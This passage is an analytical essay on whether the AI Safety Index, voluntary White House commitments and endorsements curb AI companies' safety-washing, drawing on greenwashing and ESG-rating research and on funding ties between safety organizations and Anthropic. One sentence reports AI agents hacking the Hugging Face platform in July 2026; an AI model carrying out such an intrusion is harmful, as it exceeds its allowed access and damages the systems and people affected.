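KLD's praise was almost useless to investors for predicting how much a company would pollute. But a rating that predicts conduct poorly can still change it if managers dislike a bad mark or worry about how investors and recruits will react. The Future of Life Institute relies on this effect, and says it makes companies' safety practices comparable in order to create "reputational pressure to meet higher standards."

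Supporters of ratings also argue that they make safety-washing riskier. A company risks very little by boasting about safety work that nobody has checked, but if it has received an F, boasting draws attention to the grade. Béatrice Parguel and colleagues tested this idea on consumers in 2011. When a company advertised its social responsibility, people thought worse of it if it had a poor sustainability rating than if it had a good rating or none, because they thought its motives were less sincere. A badly rated company might respond by behaving better, but it could also just stop advertising its social responsibility.

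### Why the threat of exposure can make a company say less

Lyon and Maxwell (2011), in *Greenwash*, worked out what a company should do when activists punish greenwash, by which they mean boasts that are true but incomplete. In one of their examples, the cruise line Royal Caribbean promoted its advanced wastewater treatment but had installed it on only 3 of its 26 ships, the ones that sailed to Alaska, where the law was strictest.

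In Lyon and Maxwell's model, a company has two activities. Each one succeeds with probability *r*, which adds 1 to the company's value, or fails, which adds nothing. (The original model uses general values, replaced here with 1 and 0 to simplify the arithmetic.) By the time the company reports, its manager has learned each result with probability *θ*. The manager can publish or withhold any known result but can't lie, and investors value the company based on what they can infer. If the manager publishes one success and says nothing about the other activity, an activist investigates. If the manager was hiding a failure, the activist exposes it with probability *α*, which costs the company *P*.

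The hard case is a manager who knows of one success and one failure. Publishing both makes the company worth exactly 1. Publishing only the success is greenwash, and leaves investors to guess about the other activity. They know that the manager would have mentioned a success, so silence counts against it. If they expect greenwash, they put the chance that an unmentioned activity went well at

*q* = *r*(1 − *θ*) / (1 − *rθ*),

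which is the chance of a success that the manager hasn't heard about, divided by the chance of silence. Greenwash is then worth 1 + *q* − *αP*, while publishing nothing is worth 2*q*. Greenwash beats full disclosure if *αP* is less than *q*, and beats silence if *αP* is less than 1 − *q*. Both can hold only when the penalty is modest and investors' expectations are middling.

The table shows three invented companies that each have a 50% chance of knowing a result and face an expected penalty of 0.4. The values are for the case where investors correctly anticipate what each company will do.

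| Chance that an activity goes well | Value if it publishes both | Value if it publishes only the success | Value if it publishes neither | Best choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.22 | Publish both |
| 0.6 | 1.00 | 1.03 | 0.86 | Greenwash |
| 0.9 | 1.00 | 1.50 | 1.55 | Publish neither |

Without a penalty, all three companies would greenwash. The penalty makes the worst company disclose its results in full, but it also makes the best company stop disclosing its own. Investors already expect the best company to do well, so it gains little by reporting a success and loses a lot by admitting a failure.

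When the expected penalty reaches 1, greenwash stops. Companies with *r* below 1/(2 − *θ*) then publish everything, and those above it publish nothing. In the example the dividing line is 0.67, so the middle company becomes honest too. If managers had a 90% chance of knowing their results, and investors knew this, the line would rise to 0.91 and even the best company would publish both, because silence is safe only while outsiders think the company may not know its results. Lyon and Maxwell therefore see a reason to encourage environmental management systems such as ISO 14001, even if the systems do nothing to cut pollution, because a company that has one can't easily claim ignorance. A rule that AI companies must test their models for particular dangers would have the same effect.

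The model covers what companies say but not what they do, because *r* never changes. It also assumes that activists leave silent companies alone, which they often have. Lyon and Maxwell point out that BP, which talked constantly about global warming, angered activists more than Exxon, which was loudly skeptical about it. But the AI Safety Index makes silence less attractive, at least on the subjects it covers, because a company that publishes no policy usually gets a worse grade.

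### Scrutiny and selective reporting in 45 countries

Marquis and Toffel, in *Scrutiny, Norms, and Selective Disclosure*, an early version of a study they published with Zhou in 2016, looked for selective reporting among 4,750 companies between 2004 and 2007. They used estimates by the data firm Trucost of how much each company polluted and how much damage each pollutant did. Their measure was

(share of relevant indicators disclosed) − (share of total damage that those indicators cover).

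In one illustration, a railroad seems very open because it reports 22 of its 27 pollutants (81%), but those 22 cause only 51% of its damage. Its score is the difference, 0.81 − 0.51 = 0.30. A positive score means that a company tends to report its less harmful pollution.

Companies that did more environmental damage reported less selectively. A company one standard deviation more damaging scored about 0.10 lower on selective reporting, nearly half of that measure's standard deviation. The pattern was stronger in countries with more environmental groups per person and in those with stronger civil liberties, although neither factor had a clear effect by itself. This fits Lyon and Maxwell's prediction that companies with poor reputations respond to pressure by disclosing more.

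A company that publishes nothing scores zero, the same as one that publishes everything, so the measure would miss any company that published nothing because it feared scrutiny. Marquis and Toffel got almost the same results when they left out the companies that published nothing, but this doesn't show why those companies were silent. Greenwashing of this kind wasn't typical. The estimated average score was −0.05 for companies without a foreign stock listing and −0.11 for those with one, so both groups tended to report the pollution that mattered most.

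Nobody could calculate this score for an AI company, because experts don't agree on how much each danger contributes to the total.

### What firms do after a bad mark

KLD's decision to rate many more companies let researchers test whether ratings change conduct as well as reporting. Chatterji and Toffel (2010), in *How firms respond to being rated*, studied several hundred firms and expected the strongest response from those with poor ratings, especially if they could improve cheaply. According to the summary of their results in Sharkey and Bromley (2015), *Can Ratings Have Indirect Effects?*, newly rated firms with poor marks cut their toxic emissions more than unrated firms or firms with better marks did. Some of this may have happened anyway, since unusually dirty firms have the most room to improve. Still, KLD's criticism seems to have done more than its praise to reduce pollution, as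 well as being a better guide to it.

Sharkey and Bromley then followed 252 firms from 2000 to 2004 to see whether the number of rated competitors affected a firm's emissions. Poorly rated firms cut emissions as more of their competitors got ratings, but only in highly competitive or heavily regulated industries. Unrated firms responded only in heavily regulated industries. Sharkey and Bromley concluded that ratings work alongside regulation and competition and can't be relied on to replace them.

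The effect Sharkey and Bromley estimate is so large that it is hard to believe. For firms with good, mixed or neutral ratings in lightly regulated industries, a rise of ten percentage points in the share of competitors that were rated was associated with a fall of about 60% in emissions. The firms also reported their own emissions, so some could have lowered the figures without polluting less. Sharkey and Bromley checked for this and found that the reported cuts were no smaller in states where inspectors visited more plants.

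The finding about competition may not apply to AI, where a company that delays a model to make it safer risks losing customers to a faster rival.

A ranking can change conduct without improving it, as happened at law schools. Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder interviewed administrators, employers and alumni about the *U.S. News* rankings. The schools at first condemned the rankings, but applicants and employers used them, so the schools worked on whatever would raise their position, even when it did little for students. For example, some admitted students with weaker test scores to part-time programs, where the magazine didn't count their scores at the time.

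Some measures used in ratings are hard to improve without better conduct, while others can be improved without it. A factory that cuts its toxic emissions to please a rating agency does pollute less, but a law school can raise its average test score by moving people to another program, without teaching anyone better. The AI Safety Index contains both kinds of measure. If a company makes its models safer to do well on a benchmark, users may benefit, but a company can also publish a better policy without following it.

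### Grades across four editions of the AI Safety Index

United Nations University's *AI Safety Alert Tech Giants Fail Crucial Safety Test* reported that the first edition, in 2024, gave Meta an F and xAI a D-. The table lists grades for the seven companies that the Future of Life Institute has graded in all three editions since.

| Company | Summer 2025 | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Change in score over the year |
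| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | C+ (2.64) | C+ | C+ (2.66) | +0.02 |
| OpenAI | C (2.10) | C+ | C (2.28) | +0.18 |
| Google DeepMind | C- (1.76) | C | C (2.01) | +0.25 |
| Meta | D (1.06) | D | D+ (1.32) | +0.26 |
| Z.ai | F (0.62) | D | D- (0.88) | +0.26 |
| DeepSeek | F (0.37) | D | F (0.47) | +0.10 |
| xAI | D (1.23) | D | F (0.65) | −0.58 |

Six of the seven scores rose, but the average went up only from 1.40 to 1.47 because xAI's fell so far. The institute changed some of the indicators, so the smaller differences may mean nothing. There is also no comparison group of similar ungraded companies.

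Meta rose from an F to a D+, as Chatterji and Toffel would have predicted for a company with a bad first mark, but xAI's record is the opposite. Bad publicity doesn't seem to have improved how companies handle the largest risks. In December 2025, Kulp reported in *It's 'kind of jarring'* that Meta, DeepSeek and xAI had some of the worst possible grades for existential safety. Seven months later, all three got an F in that category.

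The clearest change the index itself caused is in which companies answer its survey. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) reports that five companies took part for the first time in the winter 2025 edition. They had little reason to answer except the index. But the number was still five in 2026, when the institute graded nine companies instead of eight.

Other changes have more than one possible cause. In July 2025, OpenAI was the only graded company to have published its full whistleblowing policy. The Future of Life Institute's *AI安全指数*, a Chinese repost of that summer's report, notes that OpenAI did so only after journalists revealed how severely the policy restricted criticism of the company. In this case, press coverage led to the change before the graders gave OpenAI credit for it.

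Companies also improved their safety frameworks. The Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index* (2025) had praised some of them for promising additions. By the summer of 2026, Google DeepMind's framework also covered manipulation, misalignment (a model pursuing goals its makers didn't intend) and the use of models inside the company. Meta's framework described in more detail how the company identifies risks. Changes that would limit executives' power came more slowly. The Future of Life Institute still couldn't tell which body at Google DeepMind could halt a release without the leadership's agreement, and OpenAI's leaders could still overrule its Safety Advisory Group.

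This is roughly what one would expect if companies make the easiest improvements first. The institute presents its recommendations as ways to raise future scores "with relatively modest effort," but they include both publishing a whistleblowing policy and restoring a promise to stop development, which could make a company lose its lead.

### The retreat from pledges to pause

By June 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped their pledges to pause unilaterally if they neared dangerous thresholds. Anthropic did so in version 3.0 of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. Some of the companies made pausing depend on what their competitors do.

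A pause is the most demanding commitment in any of these documents, so it tests reputational pressure better than a longer framework does. The index failed this test because Anthropic kept its C+ and first place, even though the index's reviewers complained of "moving goalposts" and the institute told Anthropic to reverse the change. Meta climbed two places in the same edition.

A large penalty for weakening a safety framework is unlikely because frameworks make up only a sixth of the total score. If the reviewers had lowered Anthropic's grade in that domain by another full letter, its overall score would have fallen from 2.66 to about 2.49, still a C+ and still first. An F would have lowered it to about 2.2, just behind OpenAI's 2.28. But OpenAI had weakened its pledge too, and if both had received an F, Anthropic would have stayed ahead. A company can lose its place in the ranking if it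 lowers its standards alone, but not if all four leaders lower theirs together.

The companies have a reasonable argument for the change. If only one company stops, a less careful competitor may build the dangerous model anyway. Some of their leaders have also called for a coordinated pause, which David Krueger, one of the reviewers, welcomed. And if a company never intended to pause, withdrawing the pledge makes its public statements more accurate. If safety-washing is defined as a gap between reputation and conduct, openly withdrawing a pledge can reduce it while making the company less safe.

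Scrutiny may even have encouraged the retreat. In Lyon and Maxwell's model, companies with good reputations respond to the threat of exposure by claiming less, and a company that expects to break a promise could decide to rewrite it before being caught. There is no direct evidence that this happened. Competition between the companies is a simpler explanation, especially since their models were approaching the thresholds.

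### Voluntary commitments to the White House

In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, covering subjects such as testing, security and the labeling of AI-made content. The White House set up no way to monitor whether the companies kept their commitments. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. A company got a point for each indicator that its own published material showed it had met by the end of 2024.

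The average score was 53%. OpenAI got 83%, Anthropic 80% and Google 77%, while Apple, the last to sign, got 13%. Except for the commitment on public reporting, the companies had never agreed to publish evidence, so a company could have kept a promise without getting the point for it. A point also doesn't show that the commitment changed anything, since the company may have been doing the same thing already.

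Scores on individual indicators are more informative. All 16 companies described what their models can do, which also helps to advertise them. Only Google and Inflection showed that they had empowered their trust and safety teams, which even OpenAI, the company with the highest score, did not do. Eleven companies scored zero on protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, and the average was 17%. The results section gives this average as 22.9%, but the individual companies' scores fit the lower figure. Some secrecy about security is sensible, but Wang and colleagues point out that every indicator had been met publicly by at least one company.

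They also gave companies the benefit of the doubt. Meta got a point for protecting children because it works with child-safety organizations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Under a rubric like this, a company earns credit for a good deed even when its other conduct undermines it.

Lyon and Maxwell describe an older, voluntary American program in which such reporting was misleading. Between 1995 and 2003, electric utilities that joined reported cuts in their greenhouse gas emissions while their actual emissions rose. Utilities outside the program cut theirs over the same period. Members could report successful individual projects and leave out their total emissions.

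### Separating the effect of ratings from the effect of laws

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish safety frameworks. Companies can show that they comply with the European Union's AI Act by following its code of practice, which involves producing similar documents. The Future of Life Institute itself says that companies published and updated fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. An improvement in 2026 could therefore come from the index, the laws or both.

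Comparing the nine graded companies suggests that grading alone isn't enough to make a company publish a safety framework. The five with published frameworks are American or, like Google DeepMind, owned by an American company, while the other four are Chinese or French. Z.ai had been graded in three earlier editions of the index and still hadn't published the framework it promised in Seoul. But most of the American companies had frameworks before SB 53, and Mistral hadn't produced one even though EU law applies to it, so the law can't fully explain which companies have frameworks.

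The effect of ratings is easier to see in practices that graders want but the law doesn't require. For example, SB 53 doesn't require an outside audit of a company's framework, but Anthropic has committed to third-party audits. That is some evidence that reputational pressure works, though the company may have had other reasons. Across the industry, the reviewers still found frameworks without measurable thresholds, genuinely independent audits or clear decision-making authority. This resembles Sharkey and Bromley's finding that poorly rated firms in lightly regulated, less competitive industries didn't respond to ratings.

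California now requires safety frameworks, so the American companies' grades partly reflect regulation, as the Chinese companies' grades already did. A company can advertise a legally required framework as proof of its character, much as Royal Caribbean did with its Alaskan ships.

### When a rating restrains washing and when it feeds it

A rating is most likely to restrain safety-washing when it lowers a company's grade for something the company has done, and when customers or regulators will act on the grade. It also needs to penalize companies for withholding information, or those with the best reputations can escape criticism by publishing less. The AI Safety Index penalizes withholding fairly well, and its reviewers sometimes lower grades for what companies have done, but they cannot make anyone act on the result.

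A rating contributes to safety-washing when a company can improve its grade by producing documents, or keep its rank because its competitors have lowered their standards too. In July 2026, Anthropic could truthfully have told a customer or legislator that it ranked first for safety and had scored slightly higher than a year earlier, although in the same year it had weakened its promise to stop if its models became too dangerous.

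## Money and personal ties between endorsers and companies

Several organizations that list, grade or test frontier AI companies depend on donors who have invested in one of those companies. Others need the companies' permission to study their models. Some of the people involved are also friends, former colleagues or relatives.

Ties like these can affect an endorsement without anyone lying. A grader has to choose which companies to examine closely, which indicators to count and which facts to mention, and each choice may be defensible by itself. For example, leaving existential safety out of the 2026 AI Safety Index would have raised Anthropic's overall grade from a C+ to a B-, even with its grades in all other areas unchanged.

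The earlier model illustrates how much such ties could matter to readers. Suppose an endorser lists 90% of careful companies and 10% of careless ones, but lists 30% of careless companies when it has a tie to them. If 30% of companies are careful, readers who don't know about the tie will think a listed company has a 79% chance of being careful, when the correct figure is 56%. Readers who wrongly suspect a bias will trust a sound listing too little.

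### Auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence that payment can corrupt judgment comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, which requires highly polluting plants to submit a yearly audit by a private firm. Each plant used to choose and pay its own auditor. Plants paid 24,000 rupees on average, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind, cost about 40,000. Some auditors evidently weren't taking all the measurements they reported.

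Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe a two-year experiment with 473 plants. For a random half of them, the researchers and the state's pollution regulator made four changes:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- They paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees from a common pool.
- They sent independent engineers to repeat a random 20% of the readings.
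- In the second year, they paid accurate auditors more than inaccurate ones.

At plants that still chose their own auditors, the auditors reported that 7% of readings for particles in smoke were over the legal limit, but independent checks found that 59% were. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings fell just under the limit, where they would attract little attention.

Under the new arrangement, reported pollution rose by 0.10 standard deviations while actual pollution fell by 0.21. Auditors' honesty improved more than the rise suggests, because they were now measuring cleaner plants. When Duflo and colleagues compared each audit with an independent reading from the same plant, they found that the changes had cut underreporting by about 70%. False reports of compliance fell by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both arrangements at once and reported more pollution where the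 plant wasn't paying them, so the improvement didn't come just from hiring more honest firms.

The fall in pollution is less certain than the change in reporting. Most of the fall came from the dirtiest plants, which faced the heaviest penalties, and the share of readings within the limit barely rose. Limiting the influence of a few extreme readings reduces the estimated fall from 0.21 to between 0.11 and 0.14, though Duflo and colleagues give good reasons to think those readings were genuine.

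The experiment also can't show how much of the effect came from changing who paid, because the researchers introduced the changes together. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonuses began, which suggests that the bonuses mattered too. The regulator could cut off a plant's water and electricity, and had recently done so to about a tenth of the plants. No AI endorser is backed by anyone with that power. The plants in Gujarat paid their auditors directly, whereas most financial ties in AI safety run through a donor.

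### Indirect ties at rating agencies

ESG ratings provide better evidence about indirect ties. Moody's and S&P earn most of their revenue from credit ratings, which the rated companies pay for. In 2019, each bought an agency that sold ESG ratings mainly to investors. A company that already paid Moody's for credit ratings became an indirect client of Moody's new ESG business, even if its own conduct had not changed.

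Li, Lou and Zhang (2024), in *Do Commercial Ties Influence ESG Ratings?*, used more than 25,000 ratings to test whether these clients benefited. They measured each rating against the ratings of three other agencies. The favoritism is then

(*C*₁ − *C*₀) − (*N*₁ − *N*₀),

where *C* is the average relative rating of clients, *N* is that of other companies, and 0 and 1 stand for before and after the acquisition. The result was about 17% of a standard deviation. If ratings follow a bell curve, that would lift a company from the middle of the ranking to about the 57th percentile.

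Mirova's *Do Commercial Ties Influence ESG Ratings?*, an investment firm's summary of the research, adds that the third of clients with the closest credit-rating relationships gained about twice as much as the third with the weakest. Before the acquisitions, clients' ratings had not diverged meaningfully from those of other companies.

The ESG ratings from Moody's and S&P became worse at predicting news about companies' later conduct. They should have become better if the agencies had learned something good about their clients while rating their credit. Li and colleagues also found that higher ESG ratings helped clients issue more green bonds and helped the agencies keep their credit-rating business. They have no direct evidence of how anyone inside the agencies raised the ratings, and they can't rule out every other explanation. Managers may not have given any orders, because analysts can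 usually tell which companies matter to their employer. Moody's has since closed its ESG scoring business and now relies on MSCI's, according to ERM's *Rate the Raters 2025* (2025).

The closest parallel to donors in AI safety is a shareholder who owns part of both the rater and the company it rates. *The Determinants of ESG Ratings* (Tang, Yan and Yao, 2025) found that raters gave higher scores to companies with which they shared a major owner. When a change in the rater's ownership created such a link, the company's score from that rater rose but its scores from other raters didn't. Companies that received these higher scores tended to perform worse later.

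Part of the increase came from owners passing on good news about the company that was true but unimportant. An analyst who is honest about everything they know can therefore still be biased by which facts reach them. An endorser whose staff socialize with one company's employees could be biased in the same way.

Ties between endorsers and companies can bring useful information as well as bias. *Navigating New Waters*, a working paper on accounting firms that also rate ESG, finds benefits when the same firm provides both services to a company. METR would know much less about Anthropic if Anthropic didn't give METR's staff access.

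### The Sierra Club and Clorox

The rating agencies are businesses, but charities have sold the use of their names too. In January 2008 the bleach manufacturer Clorox launched Green Works, a line of plant-based cleaners with the Sierra Club's logo on the bottles. The club, an American environmental group with 1.3 million members, received part of the proceeds.

Associated Press' *Sierra Club, Clorox Deal Sparks Feud* reported that several state chapters criticized the deal and that all the officers of a local group in Michigan resigned. The New York chapter's resolution said that endorsing a product for payment "severely diminishes our conservation integrity and credibility." But the club had a serious case for the partnership. Its director, Carl Pope, told Reuters Events that endorsements from campaigners could help shoppers find products that deserved the "green" label. Smaller companies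 already made green cleaners, but Clorox could sell them more cheaply and in far more shops. The club had also reviewed Clorox's environmental record and concluded that it was one of the best among similar companies.

How the club made the decision is harder to defend. *The Clorox debacle continues*, by Montague, a club member who opposed the deal, quotes postings on a club website saying that the Corporate Relations Committee rejected the deal and the national board overrode it. It also quotes a club policy that "The Club will not endorse products." Pope told activists that the club's Toxics Committee had vetted the cleaners, but the committee's chair said it had not officially approved them.

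The board later removed the leaders of the Florida chapter, who had strongly criticized the deal. The club denied that the removal was connected to Clorox, according to *Sierra Club expels Florida chapter amid 'sell-out'*. Some chapter leaders told a newspaper that they were afraid to discuss the dispute.

The Sierra Club refused to disclose how much money it would get, but Clorox later published the figures. Clorox gave the club $470,000 from sales in 2008 (Clorox, 2009) and $645,000 from sales in 2009 (Clorox, *Green Works® Natural Cleaners and Sierra Club® Celebrate Two-Year Anniversary*, 2010). The total was less than a dollar per member over two years, which makes Pope's claim that money wasn't the main motive more believable. But the payments depended on sales, so the club earned more whenever its logo persuaded someone to buy.

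Clorox said in a footnote to its announcement that its use of the Sierra Club's logo "does not constitute sponsorship or endorsement." PBS NewsHour's *Extended interview Clorox CEO and Sierra Club chief on green products* called it an endorsement. The head of a California chemical industry group cited the club's support for Green Works as a sign that the whole industry was moving toward safer products. The halo effect is especially clear here because the club had lent its name to only five cleaners.

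There is no good evidence that the Sierra Club went easier on Clorox in return. The Environmental Defense Fund, which worked with McDonald's to eliminate foam packaging, avoids the question of favoritism by accepting no donations from its corporate partners.

### Funders who invested in Anthropic

The 80,000 Hours job board doesn't appear to have a deal like the Sierra Club's. The charity says in *Our donors* that it has accepted no corporate donations in exchange for promotion. It had received about £45 million by January 2026. Its largest donor, at more than £20 million, is Coefficient Giving, the grantmaker formerly called Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy lists grants to the charity of $6.6 million for general costs in October 2024 and $2.7 million for marketing in 2025.

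Most of Coefficient's money comes from Cari Tuna and her husband, Dustin Moskovitz, who co-founded Facebook. Moskovitz invested early in Anthropic. Longterm Wiki's *Dustin Moskovitz*, a machine-compiled page that is not very reliable, estimates his stake at 0.8% to 2.5% of the company. It also says the couple moved $500 million of the stake into a nonprofit vehicle in November 2025.

80,000 Hours, which lists Anthropic's vacancies, therefore gets much of its money from a couple who have owned part of Anthropic. It discloses that Coefficient is its largest donor and names the people behind Coefficient, but readers also need to know about Moskovitz's investment to see why this funding might matter.

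Coefficient also funds talent programs and safety research. Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, reports that Coefficient gave $36 million to Redwood Research, a research nonprofit. After AI agents hacked the developer platform Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI brought in Redwood to help analyze the breach. A tie to Anthropic could in theory make an evaluator harsher toward OpenAI, so bias may not always take the form of leniency. Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, told Smith that Coefficient is "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation" and that it shares notes and overlapping interests with the OpenAI Foundation.

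Jaan Tallinn, who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, led Anthropic's Series A, its first large funding round, in 2021. Anthropic now ranks first in the institute's AI Safety Index. The institute probably doesn't need Tallinn's money, since Longterm Wiki lists $665 million in donations to it from Vitalik Buterin, who made his fortune in cryptocurrency. The 2021 investment also doesn't show how much of Anthropic Tallinn owns now, if any.

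FTX's tie to Anthropic has ended. Fortune (2025) reports that the cryptocurrency exchange invested $500 million in Anthropic while its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was funding efforts to reduce AI risk. The stake was sold for $884 million after FTX collapsed, and the proceeds went towards repaying the exchange's customers.

### Family, jobs and donations from staff

Holden Karnofsky has had ties to more of these organizations than almost anyone. He co-founded Open Philanthropy with Tuna and Moskovitz and served on OpenAI's board from 2017 to 2021. He is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, and now works at Anthropic, where he led the development of the safety framework that weakened the company's pledge to pause. None of this shows that he influenced any grant, listing or grade. But an endorser that wanted to criticize the framework might have to criticize a co-founder of its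 main funder.

Other links are social. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*, published in March 2026, reports that nearly 30 Anthropic employees, including three recruiters, had registered for an effective altruism conference in San Francisco. That was more than twice the combined number from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's superintelligence team.

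Donations could soon make these links much more important. Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. Transformer valued the pledges at about $38 billion, based on the company's February valuation of $380 billion. Other employees have committed shares that could be worth billions, and Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic will match their contributions.

Some of this money might go to the people who check Anthropic's work. The company's safety framework calls for outside reviewers with no financial interest in it, but Karnofsky has publicly pointed out that Anthropic's employees "could be a major source of donations" to the nonprofits best placed to do the reviewing.

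A nonprofit could feel this pressure before receiving any money. If Anthropic's value fell by 10%, the co-founders' pledges would shrink by about $3.8 billion, nearly twice what Coefficient expects to give away in 2026. Any organization hoping for a share of the pledged money therefore has some reason to want Anthropic to do well. A pledge doesn't remove the donor's interest in the company either, because someone who has promised 80% of a fortune to causes they care about still wants the fortune to grow.

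### What evaluators accept from companies

METR has discussed these pressures more openly than most. Its founder, Elizabeth Barnes (not the Barnes who runs the job board), wrote that METR was "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives." At the time, METR would accept donations from individual employees of AI companies, as long as they weren't senior decision-makers and supplied less than half of its funding. In March 2026 it told Transformer that it refused money from AI companies, their executives and anyone it worked with directly on major decisions about risk, and that in practice it was usually stricter. METR's *Why donate?* now rules out donations from any employee of a frontier AI company.

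METR still depends on the companies for access to their models. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have all given it access and free tokens, the units in which companies charge for using a model. This dependence may be harder to escape than reliance on a donor, because a donor is easier to replace than access to an unreleased model. METR says that when it can't remove a conflict of interest, it discloses the conflict in the assessment concerned. But METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) explains that its confidentiality levels cover funding and relationships with companies as well as technical secrets, so outsiders can't see everything.

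Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, says on its *Support us* page that it receives funding from or has contracts with large AI companies, such as Google. It also says it created a leading mathematics benchmark with OpenAI.

| Organization | Policy on money linked to companies | Ties it discloses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 80,000 Hours | Has taken no corporate donations in exchange for promotion | Donors of more than £25,000, including Coefficient |
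| METR | Refuses donations from frontier AI companies and their employees | Model access and tokens from five companies |
| Epoch AI | Accepts company money | Ties to companies including Google, and a benchmark made with OpenAI |
| Tarbell, the publisher of Transformer | Refuses donations from frontier AI companies and their employees | Transformer names Coefficient as its main funder |

The Center for AI Safety, the research group FAR AI and MIRI had published no policy on donations from company staff when Transformer checked in March 2026. They may handle such offers carefully in private, but outsiders can't verify whether they do.

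### Why a tie doesn't prove influence

The strongest reason for caution is that an investment and a favorable judgment can have the same cause. Someone who thinks Anthropic is the most careful AI company might for that reason invest in it, work there and recommend its jobs. Li and colleagues could avoid this problem because the 2019 acquisitions created ties between raters and companies that were unrelated to the raters' opinions, whereas in AI safety the ties and opinions developed together.

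Several funded organizations also criticize the companies sharply. 80,000 Hours warns readers about most jobs at frontier AI companies, and the Future of Life Institute published its reviewers' harsh comments on Anthropic. In its article, Transformer questioned a flow of money that could benefit its own main funder.

Outside experts also decide the index's grades. This protects the grading more than the rest of the process, because institute staff choose the experts, the indicators and the evidence. But the clearest case of uneven treatment in the 2026 edition concerned military work and disadvantaged Anthropic.

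Criticizing companies doesn't prove that an endorser is unbiased, because a biased endorser could criticize every company but go slightly easier on one. In 2024, 80,000 Hours narrowed its OpenAI listings while still advertising dozens of Anthropic jobs, as one would expect if its donor's investment influenced it. But that year's resignations and exit agreements at OpenAI could also explain the difference, and even Raemon was less sure about removing Anthropic.

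Holly Elmore, the director of PauseAI US, which campaigns to halt frontier AI development, says that Coefficient won't fund the group "because they serve Anthropic's interests." Coefficient could also have turned it down because it disagreed with PauseAI's strategy, and the refusal alone doesn't show which explanation is right.

### What would reveal bias

A forum post called *EA as a Moloch nobody chose* argues that donors could tilt the field without influencing any single organization. Suppose five lenient evaluators and five strict ones have equal budgets, and donors then triple the budgets of the lenient ones. If output is proportional to funding, the lenient evaluators' share of all assessments would rise from half to three quarters without any evaluator changing its standards. Each donor could sincerely believe they were funding the best work.

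The post predicts that, if the concern is right, money from Anthropic shares will supply more than 40% of funding for AI safety nonprofits over the next five years, and organizations that recommend binding limits on AI development will grow more slowly than the rest. The post will have been wrong if, in that time, more than half of the funding comes from outside the industry and funded research leads to binding constraints on Anthropic.

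These are useful predictions about who gets money, but they can't show whether money changes what an organization says. Anthropic's staff donations may allow a better test, because some evaluators will accept them and others, including METR, will refuse. Let *R* be how much better the recipients rate Anthropic than OpenAI, and *M* the same difference for organizations that refuse the money. If donations cause favoritism,

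(*R*₁ − *R*₀) − (*M*₁ − *M*₀)

should be above zero, where 0 and 1 again mean before and after. An organization that has always preferred Anthropic wouldn't affect the result, because only changes count. But there are few evaluators and they measure different things, so a small bias would be very hard to detect.

Omissions might be easier to study, because companies have many more incidents than grades. Researchers could list broken commitments, security failures and disputes with staff, match them for seriousness, and check which ones an endorser mentions. Suppose it mentioned 16 of 20 incidents at companies it had no tie to, but only 8 of 20 at a company linked to its main funder. That gap of 40 percentage points would have a margin of error of about 28, so chance would be unlikely to explain it. Someone who didn't know about the ties would have to do the matching, or the researchers' own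 opinions of the companies could produce the same gap.

The most telling result would be that praise proves wrong more often when the endorser has a tie to the company. Tang and colleagues found this among companies that shared an owner with their rater. If an endorser with ties to Anthropic rated it higher than other graders did, and Anthropic then kept its commitments better than its rivals, the endorser probably knew more than the other graders. If Anthropic instead did worse than those ratings implied, and the same endorser had not overrated OpenAI or Google DeepMind, bias would be a much more likely explanation.

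## Whether disclaimers and separate tiers prevent misreading

80,000 Hours tells readers that a listing doesn't endorse the employer, and it publishes the names of its largest donors. Both practices rely on readers to correct their own first impressions. Researchers have tested how well people do this with product labels and with advice from people who stand to gain from it.

### What a disclaimer has to do

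A disclaimer works only if readers see it, understand it and give it more weight than the fact that a body they trust chose the company. Suppose that a share *m* of readers would take a listing as approval if there were no note. Let *s* be the share of them who see the note, *u* the share of those who understand it, and *d* the share of those who then drop the inference. The share of readers who still infer approval is

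*m*(1 − *sud*).

As an invented example, if half of readers would otherwise infer approval and 80% succeed at each step, about 24% still infer it. Owen Cotton-Barratt would change his mind about the board if that share were below 10%, which would require a success rate of about 93% at every step.

Readers are more likely to see a disclaimer on the job listing itself than one in the job board's FAQ, but they still have to understand and believe it.

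### Notices on dietary supplements

American companies can sell dietary supplements without first proving to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that the products work. If a label makes a claim such as "supports heart health", it normally has to state that the FDA hasn't evaluated the claim and that the product isn't meant to treat or prevent any disease. Like the board's note, this disclaimer is meant to keep people from assuming that a trusted body has approved something.

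Disclaimers mostly fail to prevent misreading. Tufts Health & Nutrition Letter's *Supplement Disclaimers Make Little Impact* summarizes a review of 11 studies, in which consumers either didn't notice the disclaimers or said they hadn't changed their view of the product. Many still believed that the FDA had evaluated a product after seeing a notice to the contrary. According to the trade magazine MM+M, many consumers dismissed the notice as "a mandatory statement of liability protection." People could easily ignore a generic note on every card of a job board too, since they learn to skip text that looks like legal boilerplate.

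Familiarity with supplements doesn't seem to help much. In the largest survey in the review, 48.8% of supplement users and 45% of non-users wrongly agreed that the government must approve products such as herbal remedies for effectiveness before they go on sale. In some experiments, though, heavy users reacted to the notices differently from other people, so a notice can affect one group even when the average shows little effect.

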